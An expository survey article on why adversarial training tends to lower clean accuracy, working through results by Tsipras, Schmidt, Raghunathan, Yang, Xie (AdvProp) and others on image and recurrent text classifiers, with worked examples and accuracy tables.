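In the matched comparison in *VanillaBench*, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of image classifiers by about 8 points on average on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But it made most LSTM text classifiers more accurate. Some researchers attribute the loss to a conflict in the data between accuracy and robustness, which no number of training examples could remove. Others argue that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, but that current training fails to find it.

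### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem in which robustness and clean accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

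The average of all the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. Its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training favours these features because the strong one is right only 95% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features is then centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

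Combining the two kinds of feature does not avoid the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the strong feature is right. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof works because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. On clean inputs, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones 5% of the time, and then the weak ones are right. On attacked inputs, it contradicts them 95% of the time, and then the strong one is right. The classifier cannot tell these two cases apart, so to reach 99% clean accuracy it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the contradictions. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at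 most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. The other 5% of attacked inputs look like ordinary inputs of the opposite class, and getting them right would lower clean accuracy far more.

The theorem assumes that p is below 1 and that the attacker can shift each weak feature by at least 2η. It holds for every classifier, even one with unlimited training data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, adversarial training puts no weight on the weak features. Clean accuracy then drops from above 99% to p.

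They found a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to separate fives from sevens in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. This supports the account for a linear model of digits but does not show how much of the loss in clean accuracy on photographs comes from weakly correlated features.

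### Too few training examples

A robust classifier may be hard to learn even when one exists. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes with normally distributed inputs in d dimensions. The class means are θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and the noise in each input value has a standard deviation of about d^¼. One labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error. For 1% error under an attack of size ε, about ε²√d examples are enough, and no algorithm can do much better than guessing with fewer than about ε²√d / log d.

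A rough calculation that ignores constant factors shows where ε²√d comes from. The classifier's weights are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With one example, every weight is a true value of about 1 plus noise of about d^¼. When the classifier scores a clean input, most of the noise cancels and the score is about d. An attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In that sum the noise accumulates instead of cancelling, so the score drops by about ε · d · d^¼. The attack therefore succeeds once ε exceeds about d^−¼. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the classifier can withstand the attack when n is at least about ε²√d.

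The form of the data matters too. Schmidt and colleagues analysed inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. In line with this, adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

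These results explain why robust accuracy lags behind clean accuracy, but not why clean accuracy falls, since with enough examples the averaged classifier in the normal model is accurate on both clean and adversarial inputs.

#### Correct examples that raise clean error

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) pointed out that Mądry's wide network classified 100% of its training images correctly, both clean and attacked, although PGD training had lowered its accuracy on clean test images. The network was evidently large enough to fit the attacked images, so the drop in clean accuracy came from poorer generalization to new images.

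The effect of robust training on clean inputs can depend on the number of training examples, even in a simple regression problem. Suppose most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output equals the input. A few inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number and have the same output as that number, so the true function is a staircase. A straight line predicts nearly all inputs well, and ordinary training finds one from a few examples. Robust training has to make the function flat around every training example. With 40 examples, this produced a staircase that predicted new inputs badly. With 25,000 examples, robust training learned the right staircase and did better than ordinary training.

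When the correct output was the same for every input, robust training had lower clean error than standard training at every sample size. Robust training favours a flat function, which in this case was also the simplest one, and its constraint reduced the effect of noise in the training data.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account, showing that adding perfectly correct examples can raise the error of a linear model. In one example, the correct output is always the first of three input values, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with output 0. The weights that fit it with the smallest sum of squares are (0, 0, 0). Adding the correct example (1, 1, 0) with output 1 changes them to (0.5, 0.5, 0), because splitting the weight between the first two inputs gives a smaller sum of squares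 than putting it all on the first.

The effect on clean error depends on how much each input value varies. Suppose the first two values are uncorrelated and the average square of the first is 1. If the average square of the second is also 1, the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.5. If the average square of the second is 10, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · 10 = 2.75, because the extra example has led the model to use the second value, which is irrelevant and varies a lot.

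#### Self-training

If clean accuracy falls because there are too few training examples, adding unlabelled ones should help. Robust self-training uses an ordinary classifier to label these extra examples. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled examples, this method never gives a higher clean error than ordinary training.

They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet and 500,000 unlabelled photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

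| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD, with self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Self-training on unlabelled images recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy that PGD training had lost. But ordinary training also gains from unlabelled images, and when both methods used them the gap was still 4.6 points.

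Raghunathan and colleagues also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in clean error narrowed as the number of labelled images grew, and they concluded that it should disappear with enough data. Later results fit the trend, but the gap hasn't closed. The largest run of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 500 million training samples, reached 93.68% clean accuracy, still below the 95.2% of Mądry's ordinary network, though most of its images were generated.

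The size of the attack may determine whether more data can close the gap. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Yifei Min, Lin Chen and Amin Karbasi, who found that if the attack is weak, the gap first grows and then vanishes with more data. If the attack is strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues, who proposed RAAT, extended the normal model of Schmidt and colleagues. Their estimator labels extra examples with a first classifier and then averages them. They proved that about √d unlabelled examples are enough to close the gap between lower bounds on the clean and robust errors. The theorem assumes that the extra examples are new, independent draws. In practice, such methods usually use altered copies of the training images, which carry less new information, so the guarantee does not apply directly.

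They also suggest that real networks lose clean accuracy because strongly perturbed images near the decision boundary bend it in ways that do not carry over to new images. This fits their finding that perturbing these images less raises clean accuracy and barely affects robustness.

### The distances between image classes

The data would make a conflict between accuracy and robustness unavoidable if an attacker could turn an image of one class into an image of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this by finding, for every image, the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups some ImageNet classes into broad categories, such as dogs and birds.

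| Dataset | Twice the budget (2ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

An attacker who can change two images by ε each can make them identical only if they are at most 2ε apart. All the distances in the table are larger than 2ε, and the MNIST distance is still larger at the more usual budget of ε = 0.3, where 2ε is 0.6. Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicated images with conflicting labels and some very noisy ones.

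Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is always right under any change of up to r. It computes the distance from an input to every class and chooses the nearest. An altered image is at most r from its own class, so it is at least r from every other. The distances change gradually as the input changes, so the classifier has no abrupt jumps near the data. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

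This classifier needs the distance to every possible image of a class, but a training set contains only a small sample of them. Yang and colleagues note that it differs from choosing the nearest training image, and that their measurements on finite datasets don't guarantee perfect accuracy on all images. In the normal model of Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier with low robust error exists, but no algorithm can find it from too few examples. The classes in that model overlap slightly, so it is not an exact counterexample.

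Examples drawn from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the distance test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, even the closest two examples from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attacker needs only 0.06. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in this model overlap in principle, because normal distributions have no limits. They are right, but a finite dataset would not reveal the overlap. The measured distances therefore show that an attacker cannot turn one known image into another, but they do not show whether networks depend on many weak features.

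Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in training instead. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. Dropout reduced such gaps. On SVHN, adding dropout to a version of robust self-training without unlabelled images raised clean accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19%, close to the 96.66% of ordinary training with dropout. Accuracy under 10-step PGD also rose, from 51.39% to 55.22%. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10, where it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 84.46% to 84.69%, still about nine points below ordinary training.

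### Gains on small datasets and at small budgets

Tsipras and colleagues trained convolutional networks at several budgets, either only on attacked images or on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.31 | 99.43 | 99.36 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.31 | 99.22 | 98.99 |
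| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.31 | 99.17 | 97.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.20 | 90.13 | 89.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.20 | 88.27 | 86.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.20 | 84.72 | 79.57 |

The gains on MNIST at ε = 0.1 were 12 and 5 digits out of 10,000, which could be chance. But Yang and colleagues found a similar gain at the same ε, from 99.20% to 99.31% with PGD training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell even at ε = 2/255. Adding clean images to training made this drop smaller but also reduced robustness, from 41.93% to 37.56% at 8/255.

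More training data seems to have opposite effects on the two datasets. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST with few training images and lowered it with many. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that more images reduced the loss of clean accuracy. The staircase problem suggests a way to reconcile these results. Perturbations act as useful extra data when the robust function is simple, which helps most when real data are scarce, but a complex robust function takes more data to fit than ordinary training needs.

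Digits may be a simple case because a threshold removes most of a perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy on MNIST at any sample size. They attributed the loss that Tsipras and colleagues saw to different initial weights, so at least part of that loss may have been a training failure.

### Separate batch normalisation

Adversarial training can also raise the clean accuracy of convolutional networks on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained EfficientNets, convolutional networks in sizes from B0 to B7. PGD training on attacked images alone, with ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, lowered B3's clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Training on attacked images first and then on clean images gave B7 84.8%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training, but left B3 0.2 points below its ordinary accuracy.

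Xie and colleagues suspected that clean and attacked images produce different values inside the network, which interferes with batch normalisation. If a channel averages 2 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, a batch with equal numbers of each averages 3. The layer then subtracts 3 from every value, which suits neither kind of image.

AdvProp gives the network a second set of batch normalisation layers. The attack uses this set to generate adversarial images, and the network uses it to process them during training. Clean images go through the main set, and all other weights are shared. Training minimises the sum of the losses on clean and adversarial images. At test time, the network uses only the main set.

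The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet for ResNets of four depths, with the change in percentage points in the last two columns. Both methods train on clean and attacked images with ε = 4, but only AdvProp normalises the two kinds of image separately.

| Network | Ordinary | Adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | −1.8 | +0.6 |
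| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |

This is strong evidence that mixed normalisation caused the loss in these ResNets, because the two methods differ in little else. Running the same trained EfficientNets on clean images with the second set of layers further supports this, as it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for B0 and 1.9 points for B7. Larger networks apparently represent clean and attacked images more similarly.

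Separate batch normalization for clean and adversarial images made little difference for the largest EfficientNets. B7 reached 85.2% with AdvProp and 85.1% with ordinary mixed training. Xie and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier ImageNet experiments to their stronger networks and smaller perturbation budget (ε = 4 instead of 16). Small networks did best with even weaker attacks. B0's accuracy fell from 77.6% at ε = 1 to 77.1% at ε = 4, while B7's rose from 85.0% to 85.2%.

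AdvProp also raised B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult unaltered photographs, from 37.7% to 44.7%. Xie and colleagues designed the method to improve recognition, not as a defence, so these gains do not show that a network can be both highly accurate and robust. AdvProp also takes much more computation than ordinary training. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), cutting it to 15 epochs to match the computation of ordinary training reduced accuracy to 66.8%.

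Wang, Ding and Wang suggest that adversarial training also loses clean accuracy by changing too many weights. In a pretrained vision transformer, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total size of the adversarial gradients. Updating only about that share of the weights gave higher robust accuracy than updating all of them. But setting these weights to zero after adversarial training cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82% and accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%. The same few weights therefore matter for both clean and robust accuracy, so the conflict between the two probably doesn't come only from the other weights.

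### What carries over to recurrent networks

The theorems of Tsipras and Schmidt concern the data and hold for any classifier, so they would apply to an LSTM whose inputs had the same properties. But the experiments that test them used images, as did those on class distances, self-training and separate batch normalisation, so the evidence for recurrent networks is less direct.

The gains on text and speech fit the regularisation explanation fairly well. Adversarial training helped part-of-speech taggers more in languages with little training text, and it improved Mandarin speech recognition more on the smaller of two datasets. Fine-tuned recognisers already trained on very large amounts of speech mostly lost clean accuracy under PGD training, which is expected if they had little overfitting left to correct. The budgets in those experiments also differed, so the amount of data may not be the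 only cause.

Text perturbations may also rarely change one meaning into another. Miyato's perturbations were too small to turn "good" into "bad", so by the reasoning of Yang and colleagues, a classifier could resist them and still tell the two words apart. But other pairs of words with opposite effects may lie closer together.

The perturbation's small size does not explain the gain by itself. The norm of Miyato's perturbation was about 2% of the input's norm. Changing each pixel of a mid-grey image (every pixel at 0.5) by 2/255 gives a perturbation with 1.6% of the image's norm, yet training at that budget lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points.

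Results from losses that use unlabelled data suggest that the kind of data affects clean accuracy. Virtual adversarial training lowered the error of LSTMs on most datasets. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a closely related loss on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs and got a clean accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 84.0% for TRADES without the photographs.

The type of attack seems to affect clean accuracy more than whether the network is recurrent. Training against real word substitutions lowered the clean accuracy of an LSTM and a convolutional text classifier by similar amounts, while perturbing sentence vectors in relation extraction improved both kinds of network.
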